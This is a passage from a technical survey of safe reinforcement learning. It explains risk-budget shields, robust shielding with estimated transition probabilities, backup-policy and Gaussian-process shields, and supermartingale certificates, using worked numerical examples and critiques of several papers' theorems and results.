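The shielded agent also clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on every task. Those two methods seemed to learn the constraint but had trouble earning reward under such strict limits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a limit of 50%, using three training runs per method instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy for media streaming and the small colour-bomb map while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge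 on either task. Neither method converged within a million steps on the large colour-bomb map or the two bridge maps.

These comparisons favour the shield, because it received the exact transition probabilities for safety while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn everything by trial and error. A comparison with a δ-shield or with linear programming, which also use a model, would have been more informative about the budget itself. For media streaming, the paper also lists a limit of 0.1% for the task but a cost limit of 1% for the two competing methods.

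The Pac-Man task shows that calculating β is practical for about 100,000 states, as long as the model leaves out the coins. The new shield's bound has no time limit, unlike Jansen and colleagues' ten-step calculation.

### Sauté RL, a budget for costs already incurred

An earlier method by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also adds a budget to the state, but this budget pays for costs that have actually occurred. The name is short for "safety augmented". The budget z starts at the cost limit d, and after each step it becomes

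z′ = (z − cost)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss would stay within the cost limit with probability 1, not just on average.

This suits a requirement such as "at most 25 unsafe steps in any episode", but not the two intersections, where a single collision is a violation and even the safest policy has a 5.9% risk. With an infinite n, every policy would have an infinite loss, so good and bad policies would score the same. With a finite n, the designer is again choosing a penalty weight. In Sootla and colleagues' tests on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some of these episodes reappeared at values of 10,000 and above.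 They attribute this to numerical problems in training.

On a simpler pendulum task, three standard RL algorithms were trained with the budget, and each trained policy was run for 100 episodes. Every episode stayed within the limit, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. This doesn't establish that the probability of staying within the limit is 1, because a policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the same test. On the Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes did exceed the limit.

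Because the budget is an input to the network, one policy can work under several cost limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random limits between 5 and 100, then ran it with limits such as 40 and 80 without retraining. They acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

### ProSh replaces the model with a critic

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, October 2025) proposes a budget-carrying shield for machines whose transition probabilities are unknown. It limits the expected discounted cost rather than the violation probability. It replaces the computed β with a backup critic Q_b(s, a), a network that estimates the lowest achievable future cost after action a in state s. A second network, the backup actor, learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate.

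Hamel-De le Court and colleagues motivate the expected-cost budget with an example in which the limit is 0.5. The best policy takes a rewarding action with cost 1 half the time and an action with cost 0 otherwise, for an average cost of 0.5. A classical shield would block the rewarding action. Sauté RL would also exclude it, because any run that includes it exceeds the limit.

At each step, the agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget y for each. The shield raises any y that is below Q_b(s, a), then compares the average budget, after discounting, with the current budget q:

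- If the average fits, the shield leaves the proposal unchanged.
- If it doesn't fit, the shield adds just enough of the backup action to make it fit.
- If q is too small even for the backup action, the agent takes that action and gives it the whole remaining budget.

Without discounting, the second rule again gives the 42% from the two intersections. When the remaining risk budget is 4.3% and the agent proposes to drive fast, the shield replaces that with the slow action with probability 0.58.

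The agent doesn't know which states can come next, so it can't assign a budget to each. ProSh calculates the next budget from the state the agent actually reaches:

q′ = y − Q_b(s, a) + Q_b(s′).

Here Q_b(s′) is the lowest estimate in the new state times the cost discount factor γ. The difference y − Q_b(s, a) is the amount by which the agent may exceed the estimated minimum, and ProSh carries the same amount into every possible next state.

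### How critic errors weaken ProSh's guarantees

ProSh's safety theorem states that the expected discounted cost of any shielded policy is at most

q_0 + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where q_0 is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The starting budget must also be at least roughly the critic's own estimate of the minimum cost. The proof in the appendix has q_0/γ as the first term, which is only 0.5% higher for the γ of 0.995 used in the experiments.

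The second term comes from the formula for the next budget. This formula uses the critic twice, for the current action and for the next state, so each step can add an error of up to 2Δ. The discounted sum of these errors is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), or 400Δ for γ = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 can add 4 to the expected cost. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200. With a starting budget of 10, the bound reaches 200 when Δ is 0.475, so it is uninformative if the critic's error exceeds 0.475 for even one state and action.

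The shield that uses the computed upper bound can only overestimate β, which may reduce reward but never safety. A learned critic can also underestimate β, and then the agent may exceed the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which Δ approaches zero, such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action and enough exploration. The guarantee is weakest early in training, when the critic has been trained on little data, so they suggest starting with a smaller budget to leave a margin.

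A designer could instead try to limit the violation probability by counting only the first violation, without discounting, but the error term grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

Exploration adds a further term. Suppose the agent follows the shielded policy except for a random action with probability ξ at each step. With costs of at most 1, the extra expected cost is at most

ξ / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ)].

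For γ = 0.995 and ξ = 1%, this term is 134, far above the cost limits of 5 and 10 in the experiments. But ProSh's training added noise to every action, which corresponds to ξ = 1 and raises the term to 200.

The optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments, in which the state and action determine the next state. In these environments, the best shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the cost limit, provided its starting budget includes an allowance for critic errors. In the lift example, where chance decides the floor, ProSh would lose reward even with a perfect critic. With no discounting and a cost of 1 for a collision, it would carry a budget of 0.5 to either floor, so the robot could be reckless half the time on each. The robot would earn 2.75 on average, whereas the earlier shield allows 5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose that future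 versions learn where risk is most worthwhile.

### ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks

The implementation builds on TD3. The backup actor takes over partway through every second or third episode so that the backup critic can be trained. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with CPO, FOCOPS, a Sauté version of PPO and two Lagrangian versions of TD3. They trained each method three times per task, typically for a million steps per run.

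| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's average cost during training | ProSh's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | Always below the limit | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper | 10 | Always below the limit | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Sauté |
| PointCircle | 10 | Below the limit after a short time | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| CarCircle | 10 | Below the limit after a short time | Very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
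| PointGoal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not in every run | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| CarGoal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but the spread crosses it | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS earned higher rewards but exceeded the cost limit at some point on all six tasks. The Lagrangian methods were mostly unsafe, although one matched ProSh on HalfCheetah. PPO-Sauté was the most consistently safe method, but it earned very little reward on the two Goal tasks. ProSh therefore offered the best compromise between reward and safety on most tasks, though not on Hopper, where PPO-Sauté was safe and earned more.

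With only three runs per method, the small differences in reward are uncertain. The critic's largest error is also unknown, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the low costs seen in training. These costs are averages, so we can't tell from them how many episodes were free of violations.

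## Shields when the transition probabilities are unknown

Engineers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data. If they underestimate a risk, the risk-budget shield may allow an action that breaks the limit. ProSh's learned critic can underestimate costs in the same way. A guarantee can still hold with learned estimates if the engineer measures how wrong they could be and the shield uses the worst case within that range.

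### How far off an estimate can be

Suppose the robot takes the same action 1,000 times in the same state and collides 10 times. The estimated risk is 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate from n independent trials is wrong by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 trials and 99.9% confidence, the margin of error ε is 6.2 percentage points, so if the observed risk is 1%, the true risk could be as high as 7.2%. Certifying a 5% limit with the same observed risk and confidence requires a margin of at most 4 points, which takes about 2,400 trials.

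Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it has to hold for every true probability, including 50%, where estimates vary most. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, is much tighter here. With 10 collisions in 1,000 trials, its upper end is about 2.5% at the same confidence. Even 300 trials with three collisions would be enough to certify the 5% limit.

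### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP gives each action in each state a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact values. Often the set contains all distributions that respect an interval for each next state. To calculate the risk, software assumes that an adversary chooses from these sets, so the minimum violation probability in a safe state becomes

β(s) = min_a max_P Σ P(s′) β(s′),

where P ranges over the set for state s and action a.

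For intervals, the adversary's best choice is easy to find. Suppose an action can lead to three next states:

| Next state | Interval | β | Worst-case probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 2–4% | 100% | 4% |
| Narrow aisle | 10–16% | 5% | 16% |
| Open floor | 80–88% | 1% | 80% |

The lower ends add up to 92%. The adversary assigns the remaining 8 percentage points to the most dangerous states first, so 2 go to the collision and 6 to the aisle. The action's worst-case risk is 4% + 0.16 × 5% + 0.80 × 1% = 5.6%.

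The adversary may choose different probabilities each time the robot returns to a state, although the real probabilities stay the same. The calculated risk can therefore be too high, but it can't be too low as long as the sets contain the true probabilities.

### A shield for the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the risk-budget shield to robust MDPs. The rules for declaring budgets are the same, except that β is the worst-case value and the shield averages the next budgets using the most harmful probabilities in each set.

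At each of the two intersections, the true collision risk was 3% for driving slowly and 6% for driving fast, and the limit for the whole trip was 10%. Suppose the engineer knows only that the risks are 2–4% and 5–7%. Estimating them this precisely, at 95% overall confidence, takes roughly 2,000 trials of slow driving and 4,000 of fast driving at each intersection. The shield uses the upper bounds, 4% and 7%. After a slow first crossing, the risk allowed at the second intersection is (10% − 4%)/0.96 = 6.25%, so the robot may drive fast there with probability up to 0.75. With the exact probabilities, it could always do so.

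With only 200 trials of slow driving, six of which ended in collisions, the upper end of the interval is about 7.5%. Two slow crossings then have a worst-case risk of 14.4%. No policy can be proved to meet the 10% limit, so the engineer cannot build a shield until more data is collected.

The method also covers safety rules that depend on the past, such as "after touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps". It tracks these rules with an automaton, as in the earlier example of the delivery rounds.

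### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy the shield admits meets the violation limit, whatever the adversary chooses. Its proof uses the same idea as the proof for known probabilities, with worst-case averages in place of ordinary ones. The theorem also guarantees that an agent that has followed the rules so far always has another admissible choice.

The optimality theorem bounds the reward the agent loses when the calculated β is slightly too high. Let e be the largest overestimate of β in any state, and let κ be the gap between the limit and the calculated β at the start. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2B × e/(e + κ).

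The fraction e/(e + κ) comes from mixing policies. Suppose one policy exceeds the limit by e and another stays below it by κ. An agent that follows the safer one in a fraction e/(e + κ) of episodes meets the limit exactly. With e = 0.1 points and κ = 2 points, this fraction is 4.8% and the loss is at most 0.095B.

A shield can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the coins in Pac-Man. The optimality theorem then requires that the history available to the shield determines the full history. Pac-Man meets this condition because his past positions determine which coins are left. One of the paper's media-streaming tasks fails it because the shield leaves out a data buffer that fills and empties at random. The safety theorem still applies to that task, but the optimality theorem gives no guarantee about its reward.

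### From samples to intervals

To build the robust MDP, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each next state. If each interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability, then by the union bound all of them contain the true probabilities with confidence at least 1 − ψτ, where ψ is the number of transitions. This gives a PAC guarantee that, with the same confidence, every policy the shield allows meets the limit in the real MDP, both during training and afterwards.

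Having many transitions only moderately increases the number of samples needed. The paper's colour-bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so there are 253,125 conceivable transitions. For 95% overall confidence, τ must be about 0.0000002. If a transition never occurs in N samples, the upper end of its interval is about ln(2/τ)/N. Achieving the same upper end therefore takes only 4.4 times as many samples as it would for a single interval at 95% confidence.

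A transition that never occurs also causes a problem, because the upper end of its probability interval never reaches zero. After 20,000 samples it is still about 0.08%. If every state might lead straight to a violation with that probability, the worst-case chance of an eventual violation is 100%, and no shield exists. This is why, as the earlier theorem states, no PAC guarantee is possible for "always safe" without further assumptions.

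The engineer can supply the missing information by specifying either which transitions are possible or the lower bound mentioned earlier, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability. If the lower ends of the probability intervals for an action's observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other transition would have a probability below p_min, so it can be ruled out. In the colour-bomb grid with p_min = 1%, this takes about 1,600 samples for an action that always led to the same next state.

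The theorem about reward in the unknown MDP is much weaker than the one about safety. Its undiscounted form adds a second fraction of the form e/(e + κ), where e is now the product of the largest error in any learned distribution and the expected number of steps until the run either fails or becomes permanently safe. For an error of 0.1 points, 100 steps and κ = 2 points, the fraction is 83%, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the reward. Reducing the fraction to 5% requires an error about 100 times smaller, and therefore about 10,000 times as many samples.

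### How reward recovers with more samples

The experiments used six tasks:

| Task | States in the shield's model | Violation limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 50% |
| Colour bomb | 225 | 50% |
| Colour bomb with the medic rule | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 5% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | 4,624 | 50% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and used an overall confidence level of 95%. They compared the robust shield with one that used the exact probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. They trained the agents with PPO, with three runs per setting.

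With few samples, the robust shield either didn't exist, as in slippery Pac-Man, or was so cautious that the agents were much safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, the reward rose towards the level reached with exact probabilities, and the agents stayed within the limit.

The shield based on observed frequencies often allowed high rewards, for example in Pac-Man, but it frequently broke the limit with small and medium samples. If an action has a 5% collision risk, there is about a 60% chance that ten trials will produce no collision, and the shield will then treat the action as perfectly safe.

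These results are stronger evidence against using raw frequencies than evidence that strict limits can be met. Four of the six limits were 50%, and each safety estimate used 15 episodes. A policy that violates safety in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation, so such a test can hardly check a limit of 1%. In the first media-streaming task, safety depends only on how often the agent chooses the fast refill, so there is no random safety risk to estimate.

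The implementation also achieves less reward than the optimality theorem guarantees, because it adds the same margin to β in every next state rather than letting the agent divide its budget freely. In the lift example, the robot would earn only 2.75 on average, as with ProSh, instead of 5.

### RECREG: a backup policy that maximises safety

*RECREG* simultaneously trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating safety. It discounts the backup policy's cost only after a violation, so that early and late violations count equally. This avoids the distortion that discounting causes in safety critics.

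At step t, the shield checks the probability of a violation if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It allows the action if this probability is below a step limit ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The step limits must add up to at most the overall limit δ. The simplest choice is to divide δ equally, so a 5% limit over 400 steps gives 0.0125% per step.

An equal division is usually too cautious, because every check counts the whole future risk again. *RECREG* therefore also describes a running budget that subtracts only the risk of a violation at the current step. With this running budget, unlike with the risk-budget shield, the agent doesn't have to divide its budget among next states.

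The safety theorem requires the backup policy to meet the limit from the start and the step limits to add up to at most δ. These conditions are not quite enough, as the two intersections show with a limit of 6.5% and step limits of 0.4% and 6.1%. Crossing both slowly has a risk of 5.9%, so the backup policy meets the limit. At the first intersection, neither action passes the check, so the backup policy drives slowly. At the second, driving fast has a risk of 6%, so the shield allows it. The total risk is then 8.8%, which exceeds the 6.5% limit.

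The proof leaves out the risk that the robot takes while the backup policy is in control. The proof works if the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of all the step limits is at most δ. If this initial risk is zero, the theorem is correct as printed.

### Three levels of knowledge

*RECREG* has three modes, which differ in how the shield calculates the risk:

- In exact mode, the engineer supplies the transition probabilities.
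- In model-based mode, the agent estimates them from how often each transition has occurred and calculates the risk over the next H steps.
- In model-free mode, the agent learns the H-step risk directly, as a value function.

The two learning modes assume, much as SORL does, that any unacceptable risk shows up within H steps. In the experiments, H ranged from 2 to 20. The paper suggests increasing H until the agent is safe enough.

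For model-based mode, a theorem gives the number of visits to each state-action pair needed for a reliable check. This number grows with (H/ε_t)² and with the number of states. If the limit is divided equally and the confidence is 99%, the formula in the proof requires at least 1.1 billion visits per pair for media streaming, which has only 20 states here, and about 600 billion for a bridge-crossing grid with 400 states. Training took at most several hours, at about 1,000 decisions per second on that grid, so each run had at most tens of millions of decisions in total. Model-free mode has a guarantee only as the amount of training approaches infinity.

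The following results are averages over ten training runs. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes near the end of training, followed by the reward:

| Task and required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming, 96% | 95.1%; −21.4 | 98.5%; −22.9 | 96.1%; −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing, 95% | 100%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 |
| Large colour bomb with medic rule, 99% | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.6%; 23.2 | 97.9%; 26.5 |
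| Mini Pac-Man, 99% | 99.7%; 0.995 | 98.4%; 0.06 | 89.4%; 0.91 |

The paper's description of the colour-bomb task gives a different requirement, 97.5%, which all three modes met.

In Mini Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states, agents without the exact transition probabilities did much worse at either collecting food or staying safe. With exact probabilities, the agent almost always collected the food and was safe in 99.7% of episodes. Without them, the model-based agent was nearly as safe but collected almost no food. The model-free agent collected the food but violated safety about as often as PPO-Lagrangian, which was safe in 89.1% of episodes.

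Exact mode also earned more than the original risk-budget shield on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on the colour-bomb map. In theory, the risk-budget shield admits policies at least as good, but its agent has to learn many more choices, which *RECREG* gives as the reason for the difference.

The task policy learns to avoid blocked actions because the algorithm gives them a value of zero. This works if rewards are never negative, which the convergence theorem assumes. In media streaming, the fast refill has a reward of −1, so a blocked action can have a higher value than an allowed one. The theorem doesn't apply there unless the engineer shifts the rewards so that none are negative.

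A version for images uses DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns a neural-network model of its surroundings. Before each step, the shield simulates 512 runs with this model and blocks the action if the estimated risk exceeds 1%. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the violation rate was 86% lower than with ordinary DreamerV3, and the score was slightly higher. However, a 1% limit on each step gives no useful bound for a whole episode, because the limits add up to 100% after 100 steps and Seaquest episodes can last 27,000.

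### Gaussian processes for continuous dynamics

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so an engineer can't count how often each exact state occurs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from examples and gives an error bar with each prediction. The error bar widens with distance from the examples. Goodall uses one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how much that variable changes in the next step.

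The engineer must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region of safe states that the machine never leaves under this controller, whatever the disturbances. For a cart balancing a pole, this could be a range of small angles and speeds. At each step, the shield makes the following check:

1. It predicts the next state if the agent takes its proposed action.
2. It predicts the following states, up to N steps ahead, if the backup controller then takes over. The uncertainty carries over from one prediction to the next.
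3. It represents each prediction as an ellipsoid, which is larger when the model is less certain.
4. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup controller can bring it back. If the check at each step t fails with probability at most ε_t, the union bound limits the total violation probability to the sum of the ε_t. The agent starts inside the invariant set, where the backup controller has no risk, so this proof doesn't have the gap in *RECREG*'s theorem.

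The guarantee for the learned model assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the error bars are wide enough with high confidence. It also assumes that the predictions stay close to a normal distribution over many steps, although the exact distribution generally isn't normal. Goodall checked this last assumption by simulation and found that it broadly held in most of the tasks.

The method sizes the ellipsoids using a one-dimensional normal distribution. This is correct for a single flat boundary at a single moment, but with ten boundaries and 20 predicted steps, the union bound allows a risk of up to 200 times ε_t.

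Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes much less computation than sampling. An earlier method, statistical model predictive shielding, simulates random runs from a known model and allows an action only if the results are good enough. For a step limit of 0.00001 and 99% confidence, the formula that Goodall quotes requires about 460,000 simulated runs per decision. The paper gives 46,000, which appears to be too low by a factor of ten. The ellipsoid calculation takes the same time however small ε_t is.

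### What the Gaussian-process shield achieved

The method had no violations at the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The comparison methods were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two shields that knew the exact dynamics and faced no random disturbances. These are some of the results, with the average reward followed by the share of safe episodes:

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Better of the two shields with known dynamics | CPO |
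| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98% |
| Mountain car | 91.3; 100% | 85.1; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 94% |
| Hopper | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 98% |

The proven lower bounds were weaker than these results, for example 98% for the cart-pole tasks and 90% for Hopper. The 98% figure matches a per-step limit of 0.0001 over 200 steps, although the paper states 0.00001.

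On Hopper, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned only its survival bonus of 1 per step for 1,000 steps. Goodall concludes that the method depends critically on a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set. Finding such sets for robots that make and break contact with the ground is still an open problem. Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation with more than about 20 state variables.

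### Where the first data come from

All these methods need data about dangerous situations, and collecting it can cause accidents. Robust Shielding avoids this by sampling from a simulator, where a collision does no harm. At 20,000 samples per state and action, the basic colour-bomb task needs 22.5 million samples, and Pac-Man needs about 92 million for each action. The simulator only has to model what matters for safety. But the confidence intervals describe the simulator, so the guarantee transfers to a physical robot only if the safety-relevant probabilities are the same for both. Collecting the samples on the physical robot would mean repeatedly placing it just in front of a shelf and trying every action.

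Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow the use of data logged during earlier operation. If the log contains no example of an action in some state, the interval for each of its transition probabilities runs from 0 to 100%, so the shield must treat the action as one that could cause an immediate violation. A robot with little logged data can therefore do little beyond the actions that appear often in the log. If the logged behaviour was not safe enough, there may be no shield.

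*RECREG* collects its data during training, so only exact mode has a guarantee from the first step. The visit counts in its theorem include risky actions in dangerous states, which a working shield would block. Its convergence theorem likewise assumes that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. The adaptive shield described earlier also learns its MDP, so its risk estimates are similarly limited by the data collected so far.

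The Gaussian-process method starts by collecting data with random actions. Goodall reports temporary violations early in training, before the error bars are reliable, and argues that this phase is often short. An engineer could avoid random actions by letting the backup controller collect the first data, because it keeps the system inside the invariant set. The model would then be uncertain outside that set, so the agent could extend its range only step by step.

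## Certificates that prove a bound for a neural policy

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a bound for the policy itself. Once software has checked that the function has certain properties, the robot can run its neural network without supervision, whereas a shield's guarantee holds only while the shield can override the policy. To use a certificate, the engineer usually has to know how the robot moves and how its disturbances are distributed.

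*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a certificate of this kind for tasks with a target to reach and an unsafe set to avoid.

### Four conditions on one function

Let p be the success probability that the designer wants to prove. The certificate V assigns a number to every state and must meet four conditions:

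- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.99, the unsafe level is 100. The robot can therefore reach an unsafe state only if V rises from at most 1 to at least 100, although V tends to fall at every step.

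Suppose a gambler starts with £1, cannot go into debt, plays only games that are fair or unfavourable to him, and stops if he ever has £100. His chance of reaching £100 is at most 1%, because a higher chance would leave him with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games. V reaches 100 with probability at most 1% for the same reason. Mathematicians call a sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value a supermartingale. If such a sequence is never negative, it reaches a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ.

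The fixed decrease ε ensures the robot doesn't wander forever. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and can't fall below zero. On average, the robot therefore takes at most 1/ε steps to reach either the target or a state where V is at least 100. The second outcome has a probability of at most 1%, so the robot reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 99%.

This guarantee has no time limit. It doesn't contradict the theorem that no fixed amount of data is enough for infinite-horizon tasks, because here the dynamics are known, not estimated. The method can't prove p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, since the unsafe level would be infinite.

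### A certificate for a slippery aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot starts in an aisle with a charging dock four cells to its left and a shelf three cells to its right. At each step it moves one cell left with probability 90% and slips one cell right with probability 10%.

Let k be the number of cells to the right of the start, and try V = 5ᵏ. V is 1 at the start and 125 at the shelf, which is above 100. The expected value after one step is

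0.9 × V/5 + 0.1 × 5V = 0.68V,

so V falls everywhere. The smallest decrease is about 0.0026, one cell from the dock, and this is ε. The function therefore certifies p = 0.99, and in fact 99.2%, because 1/125 is 0.8%.

Other bases give different bounds:

| Certificate | Expected value after one step | Proven limit on the collision probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5ᵏ | 0.68V | 0.80% |
| 8ᵏ | 0.91V | 0.20% |
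| 9ᵏ | V | 0.14%, but no proof that the robot reaches the dock |

The true collision probability is 0.14%, and the first certificate's bound is almost six times as high. A low certified probability of safety may therefore mean that the policy is unsafe or just that the certificate is poor. The last row fails the fourth condition because V doesn't fall on average, but it still proves a safety bound. Žikelić and colleagues note that without a target and with ε = 0, their certificate becomes a stochastic barrier function, an older tool for proving safety alone.

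### The learner and the verifier

For most machines, nobody can write down a suitable V by hand. Žikelić and colleagues use a neural network for V and train it together with the policy:

1. PPO trains an initial policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. The learner adjusts both networks on a collection of states. The loss increases with the amount by which these states break the conditions.
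3. The verifier checks the conditions for all states, including those the learner has never used.
4. If the check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the learner's collection and makes its grid finer. The loop then returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the check succeeds or the time runs out. If the time runs out, the result is "unknown", because the policy may still be safe.

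The proof depends only on step 3. The learner can estimate the expected value of V from a few random samples, since a wrong certificate will fail the check.

The first condition holds automatically because the output layer of V can't produce negative numbers. To check the conditions on the starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and uses interval arithmetic, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and produces a range that contains every possible output.

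The fourth condition is harder to check because it involves the policy, the dynamics and the noise as well as V. The verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 3, two inputs that differ by 0.01 can give outputs that differ by at most 0.03. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics, and suppose every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Compared with that grid point,

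- the current value of V can be lower by at most τL_V, and
- the expected next value can be higher by at most τL_V L_f(1 + L_π).

So if V falls by more than the sum of these two amounts at every grid point, it falls in every state between them too. The required decrease is τK, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

To bound the expected value at a grid point, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into intervals, finds the highest value of V for each interval, and adds these values, weighted by the intervals' probabilities.

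### Why the cost grows so quickly

Suppose L_V = 10, L_π = 3 and L_f = 1, which gives K = 50. With τ = 0.001, V must fall by more than 0.05 at every grid point. If it falls by only 0.005 somewhere, τ has to be ten times smaller, and with two state variables the grid then needs 100 times as many points.

Additional state variables are even more expensive. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables, so the spacing between grid points must also shrink as variables are added. If each variable has a range of 2 and τ = 0.001, the verifier needs:

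| State variables | Grid points |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 million |
| 3 | 27 billion |
| 4 | 256 trillion |

The verifier needs a finer grid when a network's Lipschitz constant is large. The software bounds this constant by multiplying bounds for the network's layers, and the product can be much larger than the true value. Training therefore penalises networks whose constants exceed a threshold.

### What the first certificates achieved

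The experiments covered three tasks with two state variables each. The policy and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units. Žikelić and colleagues compared their method with an older certificate that proves only that the system reaches the target. They calculated a safety bound for it afterwards from its values in the unsafe set. These are the highest success probabilities that each method certified:

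| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Older certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system with limited control | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | None |

Each run had a time limit of three hours, and the paper gives no running times for individual tasks.

The linear system probably stays safe much more than 93.3% of the time. It starts within 0.05 of the target and more than 1.1 from the unsafe states, and the noise changes each variable by at most 0.01 per step, so a reasonable controller should almost never fail.

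Rescaling V after training can improve the bound slightly. Suppose V has a minimum of 0.2, is at most 1 in the starting states and is at least 10 in the unsafe states, which certifies a 90% probability of staying safe. Subtracting 0.2 from V and dividing by 0.8 keeps the highest starting value at 1 but raises the unsafe level to 12.25, which certifies 91.8%.

In a second experiment, the policies started with only 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. The learner found no certificate for any of the three policies when it had to leave them unchanged. When it could also adjust them, it reached certified probabilities of 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore improve a mediocre policy enough to certify it, but only if the policy is reasonable to start with.

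### Finer checks, longer tasks and continuous time

Later verifiers save work by splitting a grid cell only if the bounds can neither prove nor disprove the conditions there, as *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes. If a cell definitely breaks a condition, they return it to the learner. The original loop could also return states that met the true condition but failed the stricter one, so the learner spent time on problems caused by the coarse grid. Even with these savings, training and verifying a new certificate for a two-variable navigation task took about 15 minutes on average on an Nvidia A100 processor.

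Longer tasks can be split into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. Lutz and colleagues used a nine-room benchmark in which each stage takes the robot from one room to the next. Multiplying the certified probabilities gives a bound for the whole route, so the bound gets weaker with each added stage. Four stages certified at 95% each give a bound of 81%.

These certificates check the state only at the controller's time steps, so the robot could still hit something between two steps. A model with discrete steps also only approximates continuous motion. For example, a variable that continuously shrinks at a rate of half its value per second falls to 61% of its initial value after one second, but a model with one-second steps predicts 50%.

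*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) replaces the expected decrease per step with an expected rate of change. For a certificate V that doesn't depend on time, this rate is the same sum of a steering term and a noise term as in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the safety probability. V only has to make this sum sufficiently negative, rather than solve an equation.

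Their certificate also bounds the probability of staying in the target after arrival. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in unsafe states, the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%, as before. Suppose V also tends to fall inside the target until it reaches 0.02, and every state with V up to 0.2 lies in the target. Then, once V reaches 0.02, the robot stays in the target with probability at least 1 − 0.02/0.2 = 90%.

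Neustroev and colleagues certify existing policies and don't train new ones. Their examples include an inverted pendulum with a neural controller. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the machine's resting point, so it doesn't cover a robot that vibrates constantly.

### When the dynamics change

A certificate is valid only for the dynamics that the verifier checked. If someone spills water in one room of a warehouse, a robot may move differently there, and the old proof no longer applies.

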